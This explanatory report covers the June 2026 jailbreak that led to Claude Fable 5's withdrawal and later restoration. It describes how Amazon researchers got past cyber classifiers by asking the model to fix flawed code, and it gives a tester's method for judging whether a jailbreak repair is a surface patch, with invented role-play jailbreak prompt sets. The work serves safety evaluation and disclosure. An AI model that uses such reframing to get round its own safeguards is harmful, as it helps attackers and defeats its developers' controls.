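In June 2026, a US government order over one reported jailbreak led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after releasing it. Anthropic restored the model on 1 July, after training a new classifier to block the jailbreak. Fable 5 already had classifiers for all of cybersecurity, so this was a repair to a broad defence. People who have seen the jailbreak report disagree about whether it described a weakness.

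### Release, withdrawal and return

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to selected partners. When a classifier blocked a cybersecurity request to Fable 5, the older and less capable Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic acknowledged in its launch post that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and would sometimes stop harmless requests.

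Researchers at Amazon soon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite the classifiers. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report, and on the afternoon of 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control directive, which barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. Willison (2026), a programmer whose script was testing his access every minute, lost it at 9:59 p.m. Eastern time that day.

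The two sides describe that day differently. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company for not taking seriously requests to fix the problem. A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had never refused to fix anything, and that officials had asked it to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes without explaining why. Both sources in the Fox Business article are unnamed.

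The quarrel may make the end of the controls weaker evidence that the repair worked. In mid-June, Axios quoted a source familiar with the administration's thinking who said that the solution might simply be "an attitude fix", a remark that Willison recorded at the time. On 26 June the government let Mythos 5 return to some American organisations. DeepLearning.AI's *Fable's Return and Fallout* quotes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described "significant progress" in the negotiations. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that Anthropic had first agreed to a set of security commitments. Anthropic had by then promised the government earlier access to new models and quick notice of serious jailbreaks, so officials may have had several reasons to relent besides the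 new classifier.

### What the Amazon researchers did

The most detailed public account of the report comes from Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, who helped write the international standards for disclosing software flaws. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that Anthropic privately showed her the report and asked for her opinion. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her.

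By her account, the researchers used open-source programs with publicly catalogued flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it. The researchers then turned its output into scripts that tested the fixes, which took several manual steps.

Reviewing and fixing code take much the same skill. A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, and anyone who compares the repaired program with the original can see where the flaw was. A script that tests a repair often works by triggering the flaw, so running it on the unrepaired program can demonstrate an attack. This may be why Anthropic describes code that showed how to exploit a vulnerability, while Moussouris describes tests for patches.

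The technique also has little in common with the jailbreaks of 2023, which used invented characters, encoded text or jumbles of symbols that a filter could learn to recognise. It consists of asking for bug fixes, as programmers do all day, and an attacker's request can be identical to one from the person responsible for protecting the system.

### Whether there was a weakness to fix

Moussouris argues that there was nothing to repair. In her view, Fable 5 had behaved as it should, because finding flaws, fixing them and testing the fixes is ordinary defensive work. She warned that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse at protecting software. CyberScoop reports that she was one of dozens of security experts who signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Their support is better evidence about the usefulness of such models than about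 this particular jailbreak, because, as Moussouris acknowledged, her colleagues had not read the report.

Administration officials described a far more serious problem, telling Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of Mythos 5. If so, anyone with a Fable 5 account could have used abilities that Anthropic had reserved for selected partners.

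Anthropic disputed this by giving the same tasks to other models. It says that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities in the report. Every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, could also produce the single exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no ability unique to Mythos 5.

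This is good evidence that the results in the report gave attackers nothing new, although Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had a great deal at stake. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because the researchers had tried it on known flaws and on ones they had planted, and Anthropic considered the flaws it saw demonstrated relatively simple. A model may also remember a catalogued flaw from its training data. Even if these results were harmless, the technique still got past the safeguards, and it may give attackers something new the next time it is used.

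Testers could narrow the disagreement by collecting programs with flaws that Mythos 5 can find but widely available models cannot, then asking Fable 5, with its original classifiers, to fix them. If Fable 5 fixed them, the officials would be right that the technique reached abilities Anthropic meant to withhold, however trivial Amazon's examples were. If the classifiers blocked the requests as the flaws became more serious, Anthropic's description would be accurate. Anthropic does not describe such a test in its announcement.

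### The safety margin

Anthropic explains the episode in terms of its safety margin, the probably benign requests that its classifiers block on purpose. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that this would frustrate users.

It then grades a jailbreak by what the user gets. With a minor jailbreak, the user gets an answer that the classifiers should have blocked, but the request is inside the margin or only slightly beyond it, so the answer is unlikely to help an attacker. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. On 30 June, Anthropic rated every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then as minor and said that nobody had found a universal one. The think tank CNAS reported that UK AISI had jailbroken Fable 5, but that jailbreak is hard to place on this scale without knowing which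 requests it unlocked.

In a follow-up post in early July, Anthropic listed what the cybersecurity classifiers should and should not stop. The entries relevant to the Amazon report follow.

| Activity | Anthropic's category | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing simple or already identified flaws | Benign | Allow, apart from false alarms |
| Finding flaws that other models or tools can find | Low-risk dual use | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a margin |
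| Finding flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find | High-risk dual use | Block |
| Developing exploits | High-risk dual use | Block |

"Dual use" means that both attackers and defenders benefit. Most of what Moussouris describes is benign or low-risk on this list, but the exploit demonstration is harder to classify. Anthropic called the behaviour in the report routine defensive work, yet it also says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. These positions are compatible if the code was only a test for a patch. They are also compatible if Anthropic excuses exploits that weaker models can write, but the list has no such exception for exploits.

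The risk category for finding flaws depends on what other models can do. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that discovered it then would have given attackers something valuable, but one that finds it today adds nothing because every scanner detects it. This comparison is difficult for a classifier, which has to judge a request before anyone knows which flaws the code contains.

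### The new classifier and its testing

Although Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor, it worked with the government to train an improved classifier that "targets and blocks the behavior described in the report". Anthropic says the classifier blocks "the specific technique described in the Amazon report" in over 99% of cases. It says that in the remaining cases the model may give information, but not in enough detail to help someone attack a system.

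Anthropic does not report the number of trials or any result for held-out variants, which the developers had not seen in training. Without the number of trials, the size of the remaining risk is uncertain. One failure in 200 attempts would give a block rate of 99.5%, but with so few attempts the true failure rate could plausibly be almost 3%, and an attacker can always try again. The same block rate from 20,000 attempts would be much more reliable.

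The second omission matters more for telling a surface patch from a broader fix. "Cases" could mean repeated runs of Amazon's own prompts, the same request with many different programs, or new wordings written to get past the classifier. A rate above 99% would be unremarkable in the first test but impressive in the last. Anthropic also doesn't give the rate for the old classifiers, so outsiders can't calculate how much the new one improved on them.

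The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards from before and after the repair. Anthropic writes in its announcement that CAISI's researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) presents those words as CAISI's own description of the new safeguards, but the wording is Anthropic's and covers both versions. Because the praise includes the version that Amazon's researchers got past, it supports the view that Fable 5 was well protected all along but does not show what the new classifier added.

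CAISI's involvement still adds some credibility. It is part of the department that had imposed the controls, so it had no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic. It also had access to both versions, so it could compare the model before and after the repair, which outsiders could not do when OpenAI changed its filters for repeated words. If CAISI published its figures for the two versions, readers would not have to rely on Anthropic's summary.

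### The cost to ordinary programmers

Anthropic admitted that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but it gave no figure. When the classifier flags a request, the user sees a notice and Opus 4.8 takes over.

For Amazon's examples, this arrangement weakens the case for the repair. Anthropic says Opus 4.8 can find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. Someone who repeated Amazon's requests after 1 July might therefore have got similar results from the substitute model, unless its own safeguards intervened. The classifier would protect the public mainly where Fable 5 can find something that Opus 4.8 cannot, and the published evidence includes no such cases.

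Moussouris thought the false alarms confirmed her warning. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argues that routine coding and debugging are defenders' daily work, and that most organisations needing help will never qualify for Mythos 5. Attackers can use other capable models. Her argument is strongest for flaws that any good model can find, and weaker for the rare flaws that only Fable 5 or Mythos 5 could find, because delaying attackers might then be worth some inconvenience to defenders. Nobody can say how much inconvenience there was without a count of the added false alarms.

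*Fable's Return and Fallout* mentions that users complained within days of the model's return about tighter limits on coding and blocked questions in basic biology. The biology complaints may have been unrelated to the repair, since different classifiers cover that subject and users had already complained about them in June. Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards on 7 August, which in its own testing cut the number of biology questions passed to another model by about 85%.

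### Which level of response it was

The repair did not reach the last of the five levels of response, which is removing the capability. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* points out that Fable 5 could still identify the vulnerabilities and that the filter only rerouted the request. When Fable 5 launched, Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks had similarly told SC Media that its safeguards were "speed bumps rather than barricades".

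The repair is also very unlikely to be a block on the exact text, the first level, because comparing messages with a stored copy would not have caused more false alarms in everyday programming. The classifier must respond to something that Amazon's requests share with ordinary ones.

That leaves the levels in between. If Anthropic trained the classifier mainly on Amazon's requests and close rewordings, the repair belongs to the second level, and someone could get the same help by presenting the search for flaws as a different programming task. If the classifier recognises a security review presented as any programming task, the repair covers the technique and reaches the third level. Anthropic's older classifiers already attempted the fourth level, blocking dangerous cybersecurity work by subject, and the new one may block slightly more harmless work than they did.

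The public evidence supports the second level but does not settle the third. Anthropic's claim about "the specific technique" is compatible with either. The extra false alarms show only that the classifier flags prompts beyond Amazon's, not that it catches more attacks. In the PatchBench experiment, CAST also caused many more refusals of harmless prompts and still missed many harmful ones.

Tom's Hardware goes further and claims that a classifier tuned to one known technique does nothing against techniques not yet found. That is probably too strong, because the classifiers that Peng and colleagues retrained also stopped most modified attacks, though nobody had adapted those attacks to the retrained classifiers.

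To find out whether the new classifier is a surface patch or a broader fix, testers who had not seen the training examples would write two new sets of requests. One would reword the request to fix code, and the other would seek the same information through different programming tasks. They would send both to Fable 5 with the old classifiers and with the new one, using programs whose flaws range from simple to very hard. A surface patch would stop only the rewordings, while a broader fix would also stop most of the other tasks, including ones the testers had revised after each refusal. The testers would also send a matching set of ordinary debugging requests to measure how many more of these the new classifier blocks.

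### Later claims and later tests

The best-known public claim of a Fable 5 jailbreak predates the repair. Shortly after the launch, a person who posts as Pliny the Liberator claimed on X to have bypassed the model's restrictions by using several AI agents together, and published screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. Anthropic also said that persuading the model to continue after a refusal does not switch off the separate classifiers. Neither side's account includes an independent test, so the claim remains unverified. The claimed method also differed from Amazon's.

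Controlled tests published since then are more favourable to Anthropic. In August, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) described the method behind FAR.AI's test, which Fable 5 withstood. The test automatically combined more than 60 common jailbreaks and applied them to dangerous requests about cyberattacks and weapons. The result suggests that Fable 5's defences were broad, but they were already broad before June. Common jailbreaks are also a poor test of a repair for a request that hardly looks like a jailbreak.

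*Feyospace-v1* (2026), a technical report on models trained for cybersecurity, describes a second outside test, in which researchers assembled 500 harmful cyber requests and sent them to several companies' models. Against Claude Opus 5, 2% of the attacks made in a single message succeeded, as did 4% of those spread over a conversation. The test of Fable 5 ended early, without a figure, because Anthropic quickly suspended the accounts sending the requests. Suspension is part of the defence and would hinder a real attacker too, but researchers may be unable to measure the classifiers without the company's permission as a result.

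AI4I later ran its automated attacks on Fable 5.1, the successor that Anthropic released on 1 September. Using the same requests and the same two kinds of attack, it got harmful answers to 2.72% of requests from Fable 5, 5.76% from Opus 4.8 and 8.19% from Fable 5.1. The requests cover ten categories of harm, many of them outside the subjects Anthropic's classifiers guard, so the increase does not mean that the cybersecurity safeguards got weaker. For example, persuasion worked on 45.6% of the requests about psychological manipulation. Anthropic reports that its own tests of the cyber safeguards, and those it commissioned from outside, found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, though this does not rule out less severe ones.

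Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* also announced that people may now use the new model to find software vulnerabilities, but not to develop exploits for them. Anthropic still passes requests to its Opus models if they involve scanning compiled programs for flaws or penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system with the owner's consent. The company expects users of Claude Code, its programming tool, to see about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cyber safeguards than with the previous safeguards on Fable 5.

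Two months after the controls ended, Anthropic's newest public model was allowed to do much of what the June classifier had been trained to prevent. Anthropic says it made the change in response to customers' complaints. The change also fits Moussouris's view that finding flaws is mainly defensive work, and Anthropic's own rule that finding them becomes less risky as other models catch up. But it makes the June repair harder to judge. Fable 5.1 is now permitted to find flaws when a user asks it to fix code, so seeing it do so doesn't show how many variants the earlier classifier would have stopped.

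## How an outsider can tell a surface patch from a broader fix

Outsiders can rarely test old and new safeguards side by side, as CAISI could with Fable 5. But someone who discovers a jailbreak can measure how well it works before reporting it, then repeat the measurement after the company makes a change. This takes only an ordinary account and a few hundred prompts.

### Before reporting the jailbreak

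The tester starts by writing five sets of prompts. For the smugglers' ship prompt, they could look like this.

| Set | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact prompt | The text that the developer will receive, unaltered |
| Close rewordings | The same scene paraphrased, translated or misspelt |
| New forms of the technique | Other characters without rules, in other settings |
| Unrelated jailbreak, as a control | A forbidden request in code |
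| Harmless neighbours | The same ship's computer, with a question about cargo |

The tester keeps the rewordings and new forms unpublished until the end so that the developer cannot train on them.

The first four sets should ask for the same forbidden things, so that any difference in success comes from the form of the prompt. The chatbot should also refuse these requests when someone makes them plainly, a condition that some published test sets do not meet. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier comparison of jailbreaks. Some asked for tips on adult dating apps, for example, which the companies' policies do not appear to forbid. Only one of the ten requests about politics clearly broke OpenAI's rules. A tester can instead look for requests that the chatbot reliably refuses but whose answers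 would do little damage.

The tester then sends the prompts and records how often each set succeeds. Without this baseline, a variant that never worked would look like one the developer had blocked. Kaur (2026) makes a similar argument about safety tests in general in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. If testers find no harmful behaviour, that is only weak evidence that the behaviour is absent unless the same method detects it in a model known to have it.

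The tester should choose the variants first and then measure the baseline with fresh attempts. Writing a hundred variants, trying each once and keeping those that work distorts the comparison. If every variant works 60% of the time, the ones kept have succeeded on every attempt so far, but about 40% of them will fail on the next attempt even if the developer has done nothing.

Sending variants to the chatbot also puts them in the company's logs, where the developer could train on them. To keep some variants out of the logs until after the change, the tester can write twice as many as needed, split them at random, and send one half before the report and the other only after the change. Because the split is random, the first half's success rate is a fair estimate of how the second half would have done before the change. If the tester then resends the first half and it succeeds much less often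 than the second, the developer has probably learned from the logs.

### After the change

When the reported prompt stops working, the tester sends all the sets of prompts on the same day, in random order. A problem partway through, such as a new limit on the account, then affects every set instead of only the last one.

| Exact prompt | Close rewordings | New forms of the technique | Unrelated jailbreak | Likely explanation |
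|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Work | Work | Works | Block on the text itself |
| Fails | Mostly fail | Work | Works | Patch that covers close rewordings |
| Fails | Fail | Mostly fail | Works | Broader fix for the technique |
| Fails | Fail | Fail | Fails | General retraining, a new model, or a classifier for the subject |

The top two rows describe surface patches. In the last row, the tester can tell a subject classifier from general retraining by repeating the sets with requests on another subject. If the model playing the ship's computer no longer explains toxins but still writes phishing emails, the developer has probably added a classifier for toxins.

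The table leaves out the harmless neighbours because the chatbot might answer or refuse them in any row. They show how much the repair hurt ordinary users, as does the second of the two scores from Canesse and colleagues. They can also indicate what a safeguard reacts to.

*The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (Salinas and Morstatter, 2024) provides an example, although its subject is how the wording of a prompt affects simple classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. From December 2023, Salinas and Morstatter put such tasks inside four known jailbreaks and sent them to the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5. With AIM and a developer-mode prompt, the two most popular on a jailbreak-sharing website, about 90% of the replies were unusable, mostly because the model gave a standard refusal. Few replies were unusable with a prompt that asks the model to play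 an evil confidant.

The model therefore seems to have reacted to particular role-play prompts rather than to role play in general. This agrees with what Shen and colleagues found when they reworded old jailbreaks for the same version. Salinas and Morstatter did not send harmful requests, so their results do not show whether the evil confidant still worked as a jailbreak.

If new versions of the published prompts mostly fail, the tester should also revise them after each refusal, as attackers do in adaptive tests, before calling the repair a broader fix.

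### An invented example

Suppose a tester reports the smugglers' ship prompt. Each set contains 50 requests that the chatbot normally refuses, and the tester tries each one once. Half of the held-out variants are rewordings and half use new characters. The variants in the second round have never been sent before.

| Prompts | Successes before | Successes after |
|---|---|---|
| Exact prompt | 45 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
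| Held-out variants | 40 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
| Unrelated jailbreak | 30 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

The reported prompt has clearly stopped working. The variants' success rate fell from 80% to 68%, but two samples of 50 can easily differ this much by chance. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a fall of 29 percentage points to a rise of 5. The interval for the success rate after the change is about 54% to 79%, so most variants probably still work, which makes the change a surface patch.

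The unrelated jailbreak helps rule out the possibility that the developer made the model more cautious about everything. That change should have made this jailbreak succeed less often too, but it succeeded only one time fewer. With 50 attempts per round, this control could miss a general fall in success rates of up to about 20 percentage points. But a fall that small could not explain why one prompt went from 90% to zero while its variants kept working.

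General retraining would instead reduce all three success counts by similar proportions. Successes might fall from 45 to 9 for the exact prompt, from 40 to 8 for the variants and from 30 to 7 for the unrelated jailbreak. A broader fix for role play might reduce successes for the variants to 3 but leave those for the unrelated jailbreak near 30.

A developer can also retrain the model and block the prompt at the same time. Suppose successes fell to zero for the exact prompt, 20 for the variants and 15 for the unrelated jailbreak, which serves as the control. The variants and the control would both have lost half their successes, so retraining could account for the variants' decline. Only the exact prompt's successes would have fallen further than the control's, which again suggests a surface patch, this time combined with a general improvement.

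Fifty attempts are enough to detect these large differences. The tester would need about 200 attempts in each round to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 80% to 68%. The tester could also count the rewordings and the new characters separately, but with 25 of each, only a very large difference between them could be distinguished from chance.

### How many attempts are enough

Even after 50 failures in a row, the exact prompt might still work occasionally. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the probability of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit on *p* with 95% confidence:

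*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. After 50 failed attempts, the limit is about 6%. Kaur calculates that a limit of 1% requires at least 299 attempts without a success, and a limit of 0.1% requires almost 3,000.

A single success raises the number of attempts needed for a limit of 1% to about 475, so Anthropic would need several hundred independent attempts to support its figure of over 99% for the Amazon technique.

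These limits assume independent attempts. Suppose instead that the 300 attempts consist of 12 variants sent 25 times each. Repeating a variant gives less information than trying a new one, so statisticians divide the number of attempts by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of attempts per variant, and *ρ* measures how far results for the same variant agree, from 0 for no more than chance to 1 for always. In Kaur's example, *m* = 25 and *ρ* = 0.1, so the design effect is 3.4. The 300 attempts are then equivalent to about 88 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 1% to about 3.3%. If every repeat of a variant gave the same result, there would be only 12 independent trials and the limit would be 22%. Kaur calls this correction rough, but correlation always makes a run of failures less informative.

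Treating correlated trials as independent can make an estimate seem much more precise than it is. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026), a study of attacks on the stored memory of AI agents, reports no occurrences of an event in 141 trials. If the trials were independent, the upper limit on the event's rate would be 2.65%. But they came from only nine configurations of the system, and the configuration determined the result. With complete correlation within each configuration, the limit is 41.7%, and the researchers withdrew an earlier claim about the precision of their estimate.

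Attempts that build on one another need even more care. If an expert sends 100 prompts and bases each on the reply to the last, Kaur counts them as one trial. A second trial would have to start again, with another expert or at least without using what the first revealed.

When an attacker keeps repeating the same request, correlation between attempts usually lowers the chance of at least one success. In the extreme case, one request in a hundred always works and the others never do. The average success rate is 1%, but someone who picks a request at random and sends it 100 times still has a 1% chance of success. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

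*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses a beta distribution to describe how success rates vary between requests. With parameters of 0.1 and 9.9, for instance, the average success rate is 1%, but most requests almost never succeed and a few succeed much more often. Someone who chose one request at random and tried it 100 times would have about a 22% chance of succeeding at least once.

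### Other reasons for different results

Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can fail once and work the next time. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, 20 times each, with different random seeds and levels of randomness. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts got a mix of refusals, partial answers and full answers. Some results varied even when the randomness setting was zero. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that estimates of a prompt's failure rate stabilized after about 20 to 50 samples.

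The tester must also allow the same number of attempts per request in both rounds. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to a small Llama 2 model without any jailbreak and had a language model score the answers. No request succeeded when each was tried once, but half succeeded at least once when each was tried 100 times. A tester who counted any success in 100 attempts before a change, but made only one attempt afterwards, could therefore see fewer successes even if the change had fixed nothing.

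Small copying errors can also change a model's answers. Salinas and Morstatter found that adding one space at the beginning or end of a prompt changed over 500 of ChatGPT's 11,000 answers, so the tester should save the exact prompt in a file and send it without retyping it.

Automatic scoring can cause larger errors than any of these. In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and sent them to three small models. A scorer that only checked for refusal phrases counted 96.0% of the attacks as successful, while the language model that judged the answers' content counted 2.7%. For one model, 31 of the 50 answers the team reviewed were just the request translated back into English.

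A scorer's mistakes can also differ between the two rounds. Chouldechova and colleagues describe the effect with a formula:

measured success rate = *t* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*)

Here *a* is the true success rate, *t* is the share of real successes that the scorer catches, and *f* is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In the paper's example, two systems have the same true rate of 50%, and the scorer is right about 80% of the answers from each. But it measures 60% for one and 46% for the other, because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each. The 60% corresponds to *t* = 90% and *f* = 30%. At those rates, a prompt that never worked would appear to work 30% of the time.

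If a developer only rewords its chatbot's refusals, a tester could mistake the change for a weakening or a repair. The tester can reduce this risk by saving every answer and having one scorer judge both rounds of testing together, without knowing which answers came first. Someone should also check a sample from each round by hand.

A prompt may fail because the company has started to restrict the tester's account. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *MASTERKEY*, left the Chinese chatbot Ernie out of a large experiment because its operator suspended accounts after repeated failed jailbreaks. A tester would notice a suspension but might not notice stricter filtering of their account, which could make the jailbreak fail for them while it kept working for everyone else. If an unrelated jailbreak also stops working, a colleague with no history of testing should repeat part of the experiment, though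 without legal protection both may risk breaching the company's terms.

Results also depend on whether the tester uses the chatbot's app or the API. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) found that models were on average 3.4 percentage points more accurate through the API. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the difference between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4. Changing the API's settings did not reliably remove the gap.

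The gap can be much larger for behaviour related to safety. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that ChatGPT-4o referred users to help 40 times as often in the app as through the API. The difference was smaller for ChatGPT-5. These comparisons did not involve jailbreaks, but they are a good reason to use the same route in both rounds and to limit any conclusion to that route.

### What a fixed version keeps the same

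If the tester uses the same fixed version of a model, or snapshot, in both rounds, a newly released model should not affect the results. Snapshots can also help locate a change. If the jailbreak now fails on both the old and new snapshots, the developer has probably changed something outside the model. If it fails only on the new one, the cause is probably in that model or in a filter that protects only it. A tester who did not record a baseline can test the old snapshot instead, but newer filters may now be protecting it.

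Customers have little way of checking whether a model version that is supposed to stay the same has changed. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, point out that a company may modify the model in response to new jailbreaks, or change the software and hardware that run it. Their method for detecting such changes repeatedly sends the model a single letter and records the probabilities it assigns to the possible first tokens of its reply. These probabilities fluctuate a little even when nothing has changed, so the method compares their averages over several requests. In the team's experiments, it could detect a single step of further training. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

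Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 API endpoints, each serving one model, for over four months. They found likely changes at several companies, including nine across 14 endpoints run by Fireworks and two across four run by Microsoft's Azure. The method does not show what caused a change, and it works only where the company discloses the model's token probabilities. On OpenRouter, a large gateway to many companies' models, 23% of the endpoints the team could reach disclosed them.

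A separate safety classifier would probably not affect these probabilities, because a single letter is unlikely to trigger it. If the probabilities stay the same when a jailbreak stops working, a tester could infer that the developer more likely changed a filter than the model.

Even if the model stays the same, the developer can change the classifiers, any hidden instructions and how it treats particular accounts without renaming the version. Testing a fixed version therefore makes it less likely that a new model explains the result, but the tester still needs to try an unrelated jailbreak and harmless prompts similar to the published one.

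### What only the developer can show

Outsiders can sometimes find clues about the parts of a system they cannot see. Deng and colleagues found that Bard and Bing Chat stopped replying much sooner when a forbidden question came first than when it followed a harmless one. They inferred that hidden filters checked answers as the chatbots wrote them.

Outsiders cannot tell from such clues which examples the developer used for training, so a tester may think a variant is new when the developer has already trained on something almost identical. They also cannot measure how often the repair blocks harmless requests from real users, because they cannot see those conversations. If they find a surface patch, they cannot tell whether the developer considers the problem solved or is working on a broader fix.

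The developer could fill most of these gaps with four disclosures, one of which is the number of attempts, successes and different prompts. Kaur, who works for a security vendor, reviewed nine public safety documents from AI developers. Kaur found only one result with the exact numbers of attempts and successes behind a rate of harmful answers, and found no information on how strongly repeated attempts were correlated.

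The one result with both numbers comes from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts produced an answer worse than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five answers per prompt, or 1,640 in total, but did not report how many were harmful. Readers can therefore estimate the share of prompts that sometimes fail (95% interval: 0.33% to 3.09%), but not the share of answers that are harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

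The developer should also publish results for held-out variants of the jailbreak, before and after the change, and say who wrote the variants and whether the writers could revise them after each refusal. It should say whether the change covers both the app and the API, and whether it was made to the model, a classifier or the treatment of accounts, so that testers know where to look. It should report the over-refusal rate before and after the change, both for ordinary traffic and for harmless prompts that resemble the jailbreak.

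For the Fable 5 repair, Anthropic disclosed the layer (a new classifier) but not the other three details. It could publish them without revealing the jailbreak or the training examples.

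## Why developers reach for quick patches

Developers rarely explain why they chose one way of repairing a jailbreak over another. In 2023, they told reporters little more than that they were working on the problem. Outsiders can only infer developers' motives but can document many of the incentives, including how long each kind of repair takes, how many users it annoys, and how companies and governments handle reports of jailbreaks.

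### Narrow and broad repairs compared

| | Block the published prompt and close rewordings | Repair the technique or guard the whole subject |
|---|---|---|
| Time | From a day to a few weeks | Often months, with further updates |
| Engineering work | A filter rule, or a few thousand generated examples | Specialist staff, new training data and paid attackers |
| Harmless requests refused | Almost none with an exact match, more with a trained classifier | Sometimes very many at first, fewer after further work |
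| Result when someone retries the published prompt | It fails | It fails |

Developers can block a published prompt faster than they can build a broad defence. OpenAI's filter caught Dropbox's two-token string within five days of Dropbox's report, and Sangfor can retrain its classifier in a day. By contrast, outsiders attacked the prototype of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers for two months, and Anthropic then had to rebuild it because it refused too many ordinary requests. Broad defences can also delay other work. In the month before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on its cyber safeguards.

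The difference in cost between quick patches and broader defences is shrinking. Peng and colleagues needed only one example of each jailbreak to train a classifier that also stopped most modified versions, and Anthropic has made its classifiers far cheaper to run. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's minimum standard for safeguards consists entirely of defences that some developers already use. Other companies can therefore adopt them without solving a new research problem, though they still have to pay for staff and training data.

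The last row of the table probably matters most for public pressure. A journalist, customer or official who retries the published prompt gets a refusal after either repair. A broad repair also makes other prompts fail, but few people are in a position to notice that. It also refuses more harmless work, which is much easier to notice because the programmers and biologists affected soon complain. A developer may therefore get more criticism for making the better repair.

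Officials can add to the pressure for speed, as they did over Fable 5. A company under that pressure has a strong reason to start with the reported behaviour, because officials can check that first.

### Motives that outsiders can only infer

Fear of lawsuits may also influence developers, but the evidence is indirect. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that this fear leads some companies to ignore jailbreak reports. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a written record of a model's risks could help plaintiffs prove negligence. Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers.

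In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) about a universal jailbreak, attaching screenshots that included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. According to the article, OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, but later backed away from it.

None of this shows that a developer chose a narrow patch for legal reasons. Understaffing or disorganisation could equally explain SpaceXAI's silence. If the theory is right, legal concerns would also discourage developers from testing their own patches on new variants, since every variant that got past a patch would add to the record of known problems.

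Google gives a different reason for not running a disclosure programme for jailbreaks, saying that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Experiments by Peng and colleagues support them for new attacks that modify a known technique. UK AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, which fits Google's view. Even if a complete fix takes years, developers can use reports in the meantime, since each one may contain the first example of a technique.

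### What a quick patch achieves

Blocking a published jailbreak prompt makes sense even for a developer that plans a longer repair. Many people who want forbidden answers can't devise a jailbreak and have to copy one. The block takes away the quick route that UK AISI's expert used, at least from people who can't adapt the prompt.

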